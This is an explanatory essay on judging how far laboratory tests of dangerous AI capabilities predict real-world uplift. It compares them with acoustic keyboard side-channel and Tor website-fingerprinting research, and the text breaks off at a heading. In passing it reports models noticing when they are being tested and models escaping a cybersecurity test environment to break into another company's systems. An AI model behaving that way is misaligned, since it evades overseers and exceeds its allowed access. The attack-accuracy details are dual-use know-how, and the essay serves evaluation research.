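# Judging real-world uplift from laboratory demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities

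## What a laboratory demonstration shows and what uplift means

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and some government institutes, test new models for dangerous abilities before release. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a pathogen. If a model does well on one, the people deciding on its release or safeguards have to work out how much more a real attacker could achieve with the model than without it.

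A laboratory demonstration is evidence that a model, or a person using one, can do something under stated, controlled conditions. The evaluators choose the target, the tools, the time limit and the scoring. Real attackers face targets that nobody prepared for them, noise, defenders who respond, and limits on access and time. The test result alone therefore does not show whether the finding carries over to the field, which is a question of external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell in defining external validity as whether a causal relationship holds across different persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. A result from one model version, one narrow task and a group of practised AI users may not hold when any of those changes.

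"A real attacker" is also too vague to reason about, so evaluators need a threat model that states who the attacker is, what they want, what resources they have and what obstacles they face. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, uses the similar term "threat profile", which covers the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model and how harm would follow. One capability can belong to several profiles, since a criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

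*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. The actor already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or access. AI adds some, and others stay missing. The same model may take a well-equipped laboratory to the gate and leave a novice far below it.

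### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the change in what an actor can achieve with an AI system, compared with the same actor using the best tools available without it. Writing P for probability, one can express it as a difference or as a ratio:

Difference = P(success with AI) − P(success with the best alternative)

Ratio = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success with the best alternative)

The choice matters more than it looks. Here are two invented cases.

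| Invented case | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attack | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |
| Easier attack | 50% | 52% | 2 points | 1.04 |

The two attacks show equal uplift when measured by difference, but the hard attack shows far more when measured by ratio. If the easier attack's success rate with AI were 55% instead of 52%, the rankings would conflict, because the easier attack would lead on difference (5 points against 2) but still trail on ratio (1.1 against 3). Both measures are valid, but they serve different purposes. The difference is better for counting extra harms. If a thousand attackers try each attack in the table, AI adds twenty successes in both cases. The ratio is better for showing that a barrier that used to stop nearly everyone has begun to weaken. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses almost the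 same example (58% to 60%, and 1% to 3%) to warn that a difference means little unless the reader knows the underlying risk.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio, partly because it can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might worry a safety team. But a ratio of probabilities has a ceiling, so if attackers already succeed more than one time in five, no model can raise their success rate fivefold, however much damage it adds.

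When nobody succeeds without AI, the difference between the two success rates can still be calculated, but the ratio requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial cannot establish this. If the true rate were 10%, a group of twenty unaided people would still have no successes about one time in eight.

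Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to count attackers' existing tools, including AI models, as part of the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* instead measures a model's help to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. A series of models, each slightly better than the last, could show little uplift at every release under the first method but a great deal under the second. The current baseline is the natural choice for a single release decision, but someone should also track the cumulative uplift.

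Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI institute uses it for harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, applied it to changes between model versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that one developer's safety framework sets its danger threshold at "material uplift" without defining "material". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success per attack, from "volume uplift", an increase in the number of attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. If a model let a gang launch ten times as many attacks without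 changing each attack's chance of success, neither formula above would show any uplift, because the difference would be 0 and the ratio would be 1.

### From a score to a harm

Most arguments that a test result implies danger move in steps from a benchmark score to a single task, then to a whole task, then to a real attempt, and finally to harm, and each step needs its own support.

A score shows that a model can do a single task only if it reflects the ability in question and not some quirk of the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that developers can inflate scores by optimising for any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark, and that incidental failures in the test environment can lower them. Even a sound score supports only limited predictions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart,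 2024) observes that a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but that real-world tasks are not drawn from that set.

Success on one task implies success at the whole attack only if the model or the attacker can handle every remaining step. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often depends on a sequence of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that, for AI agents in general, one localised weakness can severely limit practical use even while overall scores climb. Failure at a necessary step is therefore strong evidence that the whole attack will fail, but success at that step doesn't show that the others can be completed. In biology, CSIS cites a study in which AI helped non-experts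 write feasible laboratory protocols, and a trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on finishing the laboratory work.

A real attempt needs someone with the motive and means to try, and a method that works in field conditions. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, come closer to those conditions but don't fully reproduce them. Drawing on 2023 work by Shevlane and colleagues, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses the difference between ability and propensity: completing a task in a test reveals little about when, or how reliably, a system will attempt it elsewhere. When people misuse a model, they supply the motive, but the attacker in a threat model can also be an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging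 Face, another AI company.

Finally, a successful attempt causes harm only if existing defences fail to prevent or absorb the damage. Harm also depends on physical infrastructure and means of distribution, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute thinks existing controls, such as those on dangerous materials, may affect real-world risk more than the model does. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, which needs an audience that trusts its source.

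Some tests start partway along this chain. An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system is much closer to harm than a quiz on short pieces of code, so it needs fewer assumptions. For the worst harms, evaluators have to use safe substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to check first that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results. This is better than assuming the substitute works, but it could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can ethically check the substitute against the dangerous task itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, would only require evaluators to write down how they connect scores to real consequences and where the connection is uncertain.

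### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can overestimate or underestimate field risk. Overestimates can occur when easy-to-run early benchmarks suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests then fail to confirm. This leads to delay, lost benefits and effort spent on the wrong safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. CSIS argues that heavy restrictions in cybersecurity could also keep useful tools from defenders.

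Underestimating a model's capabilities can put a dangerous model into use without adequate protection. One cause is weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluator did too little to get the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one evaluation. When a different team gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A newer cause, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use.

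Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. OpenAI agrees that a one-time test gives a lower bound, but holds that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability. These positions are closer than they sound, because the upper bound that matters for misuse is how much attackers can get out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart grant that evaluators could in principle find that bound by outperforming the attackers. They think this is plausible against amateurs but much harder against states, or once the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are public. A reassuring result therefore holds only for a particular class of attacker. A lower bound on ability also doesn't establish a lower bound on real-world risk. The 71% figure shows what GPT-4 Turbo could do with those test flaws, and an attacker facing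 a defended system might manage far less.

Researchers disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a catastrophic ability is worse than a false alarm. They ask for studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, with the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005. With the same number of participants, this stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. It suits a scientific literature that needs to build up reliable findings. The case for the 0.05 threshold is stronger when the study informs a release decision with catastrophic stakes, at least where the precautions impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

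Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This precaution does not mean the companies found that the models would provide such help.

### Side channels as a comparison

AI models change so quickly that few demonstrations have been retested over a long period. Research on side channels has a longer history of retests. A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a system's operation that accidentally reveals information. For example, keys make sounds as a person types, and an attacker with an audio recording can reconstruct the text, as TechTarget's *side channel attack* page explains. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers traces such as running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic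 emissions. IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks* overview describes how an attacker can recover parts of a key by timing many operations, because a computer takes slightly longer over some secret values than others.

Side-channel attacks on processors let people measure the gap between laboratory and field results. Researchers have published these attacks for decades, often naming the processor, the target and the conditions so that others can try them on different machines. Prime+Probe, for example, dates from 2005, and its reported results vary widely with the platform and the threat model. In *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026) examined 83 papers on processor side channels from 2014 to 2024. They warn against comparing results from a controlled laboratory with results from realistic settings, such as a shared cloud computer, because noise strongly affects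 these attacks. A new generation of processors can also stop an attack from working or require changes to it.

Fayolle and colleagues found an average of 5.72 evaluation flaws per paper, from a list of 19 that includes missing prerequisites, untested resistance to noise and tests run only in highly simplified environments. Some code is unavailable or does not work, which makes retesting laborious.

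A deeper weakness of the comparison is that side-channel research studies attacks on machines, while much of the worry about AI concerns help given to people. Side-channel experiments typically test whether a skilled researcher can extract a secret, and how fast or accurately. They do not compare novices with and without a tool, so they do not estimate uplift. Unlike processors, people learn, lose patience and find other routes. The comparison is therefore most useful when an AI system carries out a computer attack itself, and least useful in biology, where the outcome also depends on materials and practical skill.

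## How the test setup shapes the result

A side-channel attack's published success rate depends partly on the machine, victim and surroundings the researchers chose. Most of these choices favour the attack, because researchers testing whether a signal exists sensibly start where it is easiest to find. A few understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

Many processor side-channel attacks rely on tiny timing differences, such as the difference between fetching data from the processor's fast local memory (its cache) and from slower main memory. Other programs compete for the same cache and make these differences harder to measure. In their survey of processor side-channel papers, Fayolle and colleagues found experiments in which researchers had switched off operating-system services, fixed the processor's clock speed and kept other programs off the cores in use. An attack that works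 perfectly under these conditions can make far more errors as soon as another program starts.

Researchers also know which program and version the victim is running, and in some of the surveyed papers they had modified the victim program for the experiment. The program is often out of date. A common target is an old implementation of AES, a standard encryption method, that looks up values in memory in a pattern that reveals parts of the key. Developers fixed this weakness long ago. Fayolle and colleagues explain that researchers use the old implementation as a stand-in, since a side channel that can follow those lookups is precise enough to threaten other software with the same kind of weakness. Attacking it is a fair test of a side channel's precision, but a successful attack isn't evidence that current software leaks its keys.

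An attack tested on only one processor model may not work on others, which may organise their caches differently. Similarly, if a machine-learning attack is trained and tested on examples from the same device, person and recording session, a high score shows only that the model can recognise more examples from that session.

### How often papers leave conditions untested

Fayolle and colleagues started with 114 papers from eight leading security and computer-architecture conferences and kept the 83 that fitted their scope, which together describe 218 attacks. One researcher assessed each paper, a second checked the assessment, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They judged papers against their own claims, so they did not penalize a paper about a feature found only in Apple's M1 chip for testing only that chip. In doubtful cases they chose the lenient reading.

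The 19 flaws fall into three categories. Seven are omissions from the tests, such as reporting no error rate; four are improper comparisons, which include tests run only in highly simplified settings; and eight are missing information, such as unavailable code. The average of 5.72 flaws per paper includes partial flaws, where the paper gave some of the information or left it implicit. The median paper had three full flaws and two partial ones, and 77 of the 83 papers had at least one full flaw.

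| Flaw | Papers it applied to | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test of resistance to noise | 81 | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| Tested on a single platform | 82 | 20.7% | 0% |
| Tested in a single configuration | 82 | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Tested only in highly controlled or simplified settings | 83 | 16.9% | 0% |
| Missing or unclear prerequisites | 79 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Unfair comparison with earlier work | 52 | 67.3% | 3.8% |
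| No code or materials | 83 | 49.4% | 24.1% |

All but 14 of the 83 papers tested attacks outside highly controlled settings, but far fewer measured how the more realistic conditions affected the attack. Noise mattered in 81 papers, of which 30 tested it adequately, 21 tested it partially, and 30 didn't test it. A partial test might be a statement that the attack works in noisy surroundings, with no figures to support it. A paper can therefore use a realistic setup without testing noise adequately. For example, running the attack once on an ordinary working computer shows that it can survive some noise, but not how quickly it gets worse as the machine gets busier.

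The figure for platforms probably also makes the testing look broader than it was. Some papers that used several processors chose models from one manufacturer and one generation, so their results are weak evidence about the rest of the market. In 10.1% of papers, the attack's prerequisites were fully or partly unclear, usually because the paper didn't make clear whether the attacker and victim had to share memory or what hardware the attack needed. Without this information, a reader can't tell whom the attack threatens, even if its success rate is high.

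Unfair comparison was the most common full flaw. Researchers typically compared their result with a raw number from an older paper that used different hardware, settings or types of attacker. Fayolle and colleagues think this may be worse than no comparison, because it creates a false sense of superiority. They also found one paper in which the researchers recovered a single byte of a secret and extrapolated to the rest, and another in which they corrected errors by hand.

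The survey covers research on new ways of measuring a processor's behaviour, a narrower scope than "side-channel attacks" suggests. It excludes Spectre, Meltdown and similar attacks, which exploit traces of work that a processor starts in advance and then discards. It also excludes papers whose main contribution is an attack on one particular piece of encryption software, and some of those may be the closest to real targets. Fayolle and colleagues reviewed the papers' evidence without rerunning the attacks, so each flaw they counted means that something went unmeasured, not that the attack would fail. The survey also can't show how many percentage points an attack would lose on a noisy machine, which would take experiments that change the conditions and measure again.

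### Recognising typed keys from their sound

Since 2004, researchers have tried in several experiments to recover typed text from recordings of keyboards, mostly using slight differences in how the keys sound.

Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*, reported that a neural network correctly identified 95% of key presses on a MacBook Pro from their sound. A phone recorded the presses from 17 centimetres away, on a folded cloth that reduced vibration from the desk. The researchers pressed each of 36 letter and number keys 25 times in a row, then randomly split the presses into training and test sets. The network identified 171 of the 180 test presses correctly. Guessing would have produced about five, so the sounds clearly carry information. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is roughly 91% to 97%, but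 this range applies only to presses of the same kind on that laptop, with the phone in the same place.

All 25 presses of a key were in one recording, so the training and test presses came from the same recordings. Anything peculiar to one recording, such as a faint hum, could have helped the network identify the key. It is mildly reassuring that five of the nine errors were one key away from the right answer, as one would expect if the network was detecting where on the keyboard the sound came from. Even so, pressing one key 25 times is very different from typing a sentence, where each finger has to travel from the last key and sounds can overlap.

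Harrison and colleagues reached 93% accuracy on recordings made through the video-call program Zoom, but that result was sensitive to a seemingly minor choice about how to divide the key presses. During development, the network's best accuracy was 96% when the researchers divided the presses at random and 44% when they made sure every key was equally represented, with the same learning rate and number of training rounds. They suspect that Zoom's noise reduction had distorted some keys more than others.

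#### Other keyboards

Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards and tested how accurately networks identified key presses when the victim's keyboard was not in the training data. A network of the same family as Harrison's identified 90.7% of presses on familiar keyboards and 49.6% on unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of three other standard networks fell by 37 to 41 percentage points.

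The cause seems to be that the networks learn the sound of the particular keyboard as well as the differences between its keys. A laptop's case and switches affect the sound of every keypress. A simple classifier could identify which keyboard a press came from 94.2% of the time, using the internal representations of one version of Maurya and colleagues' system. After they added a step to filter out the keyboard's characteristics, this fell to 21.7%. Their full method scored 98.9% on familiar keyboards and 81.3% on unfamiliar ones. That is a large improvement, but a reader who saw only the 98.9% would not know that the score was nearly 18 points lower on unfamiliar keyboards.

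#### Background noise

In 2026, Przybytniowska, Żychowski and Mańdziuk at the Warsaw University of Technology ran a similar experiment with noise, described in *Deep Learning for Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards. Sterile vs. Noisy Environments*. They first matched the laboratory result, scoring 95.23% on Harrison's recordings. They then recorded a MacBook in a quiet home, beside an open window, near a washing machine and near a dishwasher.

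| Training recordings | Tested on quiet recordings | Tested on noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet only | 87.57% | 13.48% |
| Noisy only | 71.01% | 78.72% |

When tested on quiet recordings, the model trained on quiet sound scores more than 16 points higher than the other model, so it looks like the greater threat. With a dishwasher running, it is close to useless, while the other model's performance hardly drops. An evaluator who tested both only in a silent room would have misjudged which model was the greater threat.

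The 13.48% figure also overstates how well noise protects people, because the test setup was unfavourable to the attacker, who in practice can record some noisy typing and train on that. In *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, Ayati, Park and colleagues likewise say the leading models have limited robustness to realistic noise, and they propose language models as a remedy.

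The Warsaw comparison is imperfect because its two rows come from different network designs. This probably matters little, since the two designs scored within a point of each other overall when trained on all the recordings. A more serious limit is that the noisy tests used the same three sources of noise as the noisy training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model would work with conversation in a café. The recordings also cover only one family of keyboards and few typists.

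Przybytniowska and colleagues then gave the garbled output to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, to repair. For short English sentences typed in noise, the average number of wrong characters fell from 8.41 to 0.37. The worst case still had nine errors, and some repairs were fluent but wrong. One repaired database command selected users registered after 2023 instead of 2024.

#### Free typing

*Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards Based on Typing Patterns* (Taheritajar, 2024) reported a much lower average of 43%. Twenty people typed in their own way, on keyboards the study did not prescribe, with ordinary background noise and a laptop's built-in microphone. The method used only an English dictionary and the time between key presses, not the distinct sound of each key.

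The average covers a wide range of typists. The method's success depended closely on how regular a person's rhythm was, and the steadiest participant's typing was the easiest to decode. Taheritajar expects the method to do badly against people who rarely use a computer, because their rhythm varies, and against professional typists, because their key sounds overlap.

Taheritajar calls these conditions realistic, which is accurate for the noise and the typing. But they also favoured the attacker, who had samples of the victim's typing with the matching text and a perfect method for splitting the recording into words. A setup can be realistic in only some respects, so the word "realistic" in an abstract is weak evidence that an attack would work outside the laboratory.

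#### The 99% result

The highest accuracy comes from *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed typed English from the sound of the keys. The system needed no labelled recordings of the victim's keyboard. It grouped similar sounds and used language models to work out which letters would turn the sequence into sensible text. It got one character wrong with 100 keystrokes (99.00% accuracy) and one wrong with 150 (99.33%).

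Those two figures come from one English passage, typed on one MacBook with a phone beside it. The researchers call this setup favourable to the attacker. They typed all the text themselves, using only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops.

The researchers then tested worse conditions, which makes the study more useful than its headline result alone. Using four laptops and three other texts, they recorded from three metres away along the same desk, through a wall, and over online meetings. Accuracy still often passed 90%, but usually only after 150 to 250 keystrokes. The meeting results varied most. On Microsoft Teams, accuracy for two of the laptops stayed below 50% for up to 200 keystrokes, then rose above 90% with longer recordings. Worse conditions mostly meant that the attack needed more data, so it would still expose someone typing a long email but might not expose someone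 typing a one-line reply.

The researchers switched off noise suppression for the meeting tests because some users lack it or turn it off. They acknowledge that strong suppression makes the attack less practical. The over-90% figures therefore apply to calls without noise suppression, and the study does not measure how common those calls are.

### Why the percentages do not line up

Almost everything changed between the studies, so their headline figures (95%, 43% and 99%, in date order) don't show that a laboratory result collapsed in the real world and then recovered.

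| Study | What people typed | What the attacker had to learn from | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, 95% | The same key 25 times in a row | Labelled presses from the same recordings | Single keys |
| Taheritajar, 43% | Common English words | Labelled typing by the same person | Whole words |
| Przybytniowska and colleagues, 13% to 88% | Keys in quiet and noisy rooms | Labelled presses from the same laptop | Single keys |
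| Maurya and colleagues, 50% or 81% on new keyboards | A set paragraph and special keys | Labelled presses from other keyboards | Single keys |
| Okada and colleagues, 99% | English prose | The recording itself, with no labels | Characters after correction by language models |

The unit of measurement alone can make a large difference to reported accuracy. If a system gets 95% of keys right and its errors are independent, it gets all of a five-letter word right only about 77% of the time. Correction by a language model can raise accuracy. Okada and colleagues' system identified 47% of the 100 keystrokes correctly on its first reading and 99% after repeated rounds of correction. Harrison and colleagues used no language model, and one couldn't have helped in their test because pressing the same key 25 times doesn't produce words.

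The effect of the setup is even clearer with passwords, where grammar can't help. Przybytniowska and colleagues tested ten-character passwords that mixed letters, digits and symbols, and their model's first guess was right at least half the time (the median number of guesses was one). Okada and colleagues tested ten-letter passwords of random lower-case letters, which should be easier. Even after listening to 426 keystrokes of ordinary text, their system guessed right the first time in about 22% of trials. Przybytniowska's model had learned from labelled recordings of MacBook keyboards, while Okada's had only the victim's own typing to learn from, recorded three metres away. Both results are correct for their setups, but neither is a general success rate for stealing passwords by sound.

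Comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies. When Maurya and colleagues run one network on familiar and unfamiliar keyboards, the difference is a reasonable estimate of how much worse that network does on a new one. The gap between Harrison's 95% and Taheritajar's 43% doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference between the two studies.

### Asking the same of an AI evaluation

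Suppose an evaluation finds that an AI agent broke into 80% of its test systems. The evaluators chose the software and its version, the task description, the tools, and the number of attempts. Usually, they also made sure that a way in existed. Readers need to know these conditions because each one limits what the 80% covers. If the test uses old, publicly documented flaws, the targets are outdated and the agent may have read about the flaws in training. Success would still be worrying, since many real systems run old software, but it would be weak evidence that the agent can find flaws nobody has described.

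The result also depends on which conditions the evaluators varied. Fifty tasks that one team built from one template are like 900 key presses on one laptop. Adding more would reduce the statistical error but wouldn't show how the agent performs against a different kind of target. Maurya and colleagues kept whole keyboards out of the training data. Evaluators could similarly hold back whole software products or network designs until they have finished tuning the agent's prompts and tools.

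Among the most informative results is how an agent's success rate changes as conditions get worse. Evaluators could repeat the same tasks with more irrelevant machines on the network, less documentation, or tools that sometimes fail, and report the success rate at each level of difficulty. They could also add defenders, which simulated networks often lack, though this is a larger change. Without these tests, two agents that both score 80% look equally dangerous, even though one might fall to 70% under mild disruption and the other to 15%.

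However, evaluators shouldn't make every condition harder. They should set the conditions an attacker controls about as well as a capable attacker could. In a keyboard attack, these include the microphone and the training recordings, and for an AI agent they include the prompts, tools and number of attempts. GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher with better supporting software, which shows how much a poor setup can understate a model's capability. Evaluators should vary the conditions that are mostly outside the attacker's control, such as the victim's keyboard, the noise in the room and the version of the target's software.

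When attackers can choose their victims, though, the average over all targets underestimates their success. An attacker who wants to read one particular person's typing has to accept that person's rhythm, but one who will settle for anybody in the office can listen to everyone and keep the results from the steadiest typist. Taheritajar's 43% is too low for the second attacker. The same goes for a criminal who runs an AI agent against thousands of companies and needs only the few whose systems resemble the test.

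## Why rare targets turn accurate attacks into unreliable ones

A high laboratory score can be badly misleading when an attacker has to pick a few interesting cases out of many dull ones, because even a small error rate on the dull cases can produce more false alarms than real finds. An attacker who records one person's keyboard doesn't have to search this way, because they already know whose typing they want.

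Researchers have argued about this for more than a decade over website fingerprinting, a side-channel attack on Tor. About three million people a day use Tor to browse the web anonymously. It sends their encrypted traffic through three computers, called relays, run mostly by volunteers. The entry relay can see who the user is and the exit relay can see which site they are visiting, but neither can see both. An internet provider, or whoever runs the entry relay, can't read a user's traffic but can record its amount, direction and timing. A page full of pictures produces a different pattern from a page of text, so the attacker trains a classifier on example visits and uses it to guess which page the user is loading.

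The first such attack on Tor, in 2009, identified 3% of visits among 775 pages. By 2013, other researchers reported identifying over 90% among 100 pages. Opinion has since swung more than once on whether the attack would work on real users.

### Closed and open worlds

In a closed-world test, users visit only pages on the attacker's list, and the classifier has to identify which one. In an open-world test, users can also visit pages the attacker doesn't monitor, and the classifier has to reject those. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) defends closed-world tests as a controlled, reproducible way to compare attacks, but acknowledges that they don't fully reflect real browsing.

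Accuracy means little in an open world where targets are rare. If one visit in 1,001 is to a monitored page, a program that always answers "unmonitored" is 99.9% accurate and never finds anything. Two other measures are more useful. Recall is the share of monitored visits that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all visits that are to monitored pages:

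Precision = recall ÷ (recall + r × false-positive rate)

Here r is the number of unmonitored visits for each monitored one, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmonitored visits that raise an alarm. Each monitored visit raises a correct alarm with a probability equal to the recall, and the r unmonitored visits that go with it raise, on average, r × the false-positive rate in false alarms. Precision is the correct alarms divided by all alarms, which gives the formula.

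The formula simplifies one from Wang (2020), *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*. Wang's version also counts "wrong positives", where the classifier mistakes one monitored page for another. Their number doesn't grow with r, so they matter less when targets are rare. Wang pointed out that earlier researchers often calculated precision from the raw counts in their tests, which typically had about as many monitored visits as unmonitored ones. They unintentionally assumed that about half of people's page visits are to pages the attacker is looking for.

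To find more realistic values, Wang asked acquaintances to run a small program on their browser histories. For the 100 most popular pages, r was between 14 and 33 for the four people whose results were reported. For 100 pages that some countries ban, mostly file-sharing and streaming sites, it ranged from 274 to 54,338, though the highest figure is based on a single visit. Four people's ordinary browsing is weak evidence about Tor users, but it suggests that r can be a hundred or more times higher for a list of pages a censor might care about than for a list of popular pages.

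### The assumptions that failed in 2014

*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) trained classifiers on 100 popular home pages and then changed one condition at a time.

| Difference between training and use | Accuracy under matching conditions | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A second page loading in the background | 77% | 10% |
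| Trained on a newer version of the Tor browser, used on an older one | 80% | 7% |
| Trained in Leuven, used in New York | 67% | 9% |
| Trained in Singapore, used in New York | 76% | 69% |

Age also mattered because web pages change, and accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days. Distance seems to have mattered less than the type of connection, since the Singapore and New York machines were in one company's data centres, while the Leuven machine was on a university network.

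An attacker can avoid some of these failures by copying the victim's browser version and connection. This is feasible against one known person but much harder against everyone an internet provider serves. Juarez and colleagues therefore concluded that mass surveillance by this method was infeasible in most cases, with exceptions such as a whistleblowing site with a distinctive pattern that rarely changes.

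They also showed how much precision depends on the base rate, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. Their classifier monitored four pages in an open world of about 35,000, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. If users were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, only 0.4% of alarms would be right. That assumption makes precision too low when the four pages include Google's and Facebook's. In browsing records from real users, 3.5% of visits were to the four home pages, which raises precision to 53%. For four less popular pages, with 0.5% of visits, the formula gives about 13% (the paper prints 0.13%, apparently a slip).

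An attacker can reduce false alarms by discarding guesses the classifier is unsure of. When Juarez and colleagues tried this, false alarms fell from 647 to 235, which they considered only a partial solution. Six years later, Wang used stricter rules for accepting a guess and raised precision at r = 1,000 to at least 86%, compared with 14% for the best earlier attack. The classifier then caught only about 38% of monitored visits, but that trade-off is worthwhile for an attacker who can wait for a second or third visit. Wang's visits all came from an automated browser on one machine, so the result showed that the base-rate problem could be solved in the laboratory but left the other failures found in 2014 mostly unresolved.

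### Real traffic in 2022

Almost all of this research used artificial visits, because someone watching the entry to Tor can't see which sites real users are loading and so has no labelled examples to learn from. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, avoided this problem by running an exit relay, where the site's domain name is visible but the user is anonymous. In one week they observed 3.9 million traces (records of the traffic on one connection through Tor) from more than 670,000 websites.

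The attack's accuracy was above 95% when the researchers monitored 5 popular sites, but fell below 80% for 25 sites and below 60% for 100. They concluded that the attack was likely infeasible in the real world for anyone monitoring more than a small set of sites.

On real traffic, a classifier trained on artificial visits made by an automated browser had an average precision (precision averaged over the range of possible alarm thresholds) of only 0.03, compared with 0.52 for one trained on real visits. Even the 0.52 was the best result from ten randomly chosen groups of five sites.

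Less popular sites were harder still to identify. On a list of sites of varied popularity, accuracy was around 60%, but average precision barely reached 0.1. Cherubin and colleagues traced much of the accuracy to one site that was very busy and easy to recognise. They suspected the visits to it were the Tor browser checking for updates.

Later measurements made the attack look harder again. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, recorded 13.9 million connections to 1.1 million domains, and saw 80% of those domains only once. Among domains with enough data to compare, the typical one accounted for about one connection in 2,000, compared with one in 100 and one in 250 in two of the better artificial datasets. An attack precise enough for those datasets could therefore produce mostly false alarms on the real network.

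*Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven attacks on this genuine data. The best attack had a precision of 50.3% at r = 1 and 36.3% at r = 5. Rare targets can't fully explain the low precision, since it was poor even with equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored visits. If the classifier ran with the same settings both times, Wang's full formula implies that, for every ten correct identifications at r = 1, it mistook one monitored site for another about eight times and raised about two false alarms on unmonitored sites.

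### A stronger attacker in 2026

The verdict changed again in March 2026, when Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang published *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. For the unmonitored background, they ran an entry relay and recorded the traffic patterns of real users passing through it, without storing the users' addresses or trying to work out which sites they were visiting. For the monitored visits, they had automated browsers in several countries load 103 chosen pages through the same relay. With a second round of collection, the dataset has more than 800,000 traces.

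Their best attack had a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 at a base rate of 9%, or r = 10. They trained it on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada, the kind of mismatch that had ruined some of the 2014 results.

The results depended heavily on the classifier. The best one dates from 2018 and uses only the direction of the traffic. Two newer classifiers, which rely more on timing, found 3% and 0.4% of the monitored visits in the same test, although both found over 95% when the training data included both countries. Anyone who had tested only the two newer classifiers would have concluded that the attack doesn't work. A real attacker needs only one method that works, and could find it by testing on their own machines in two countries, as the researchers did.

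#### How the 2022 test held the attacker back

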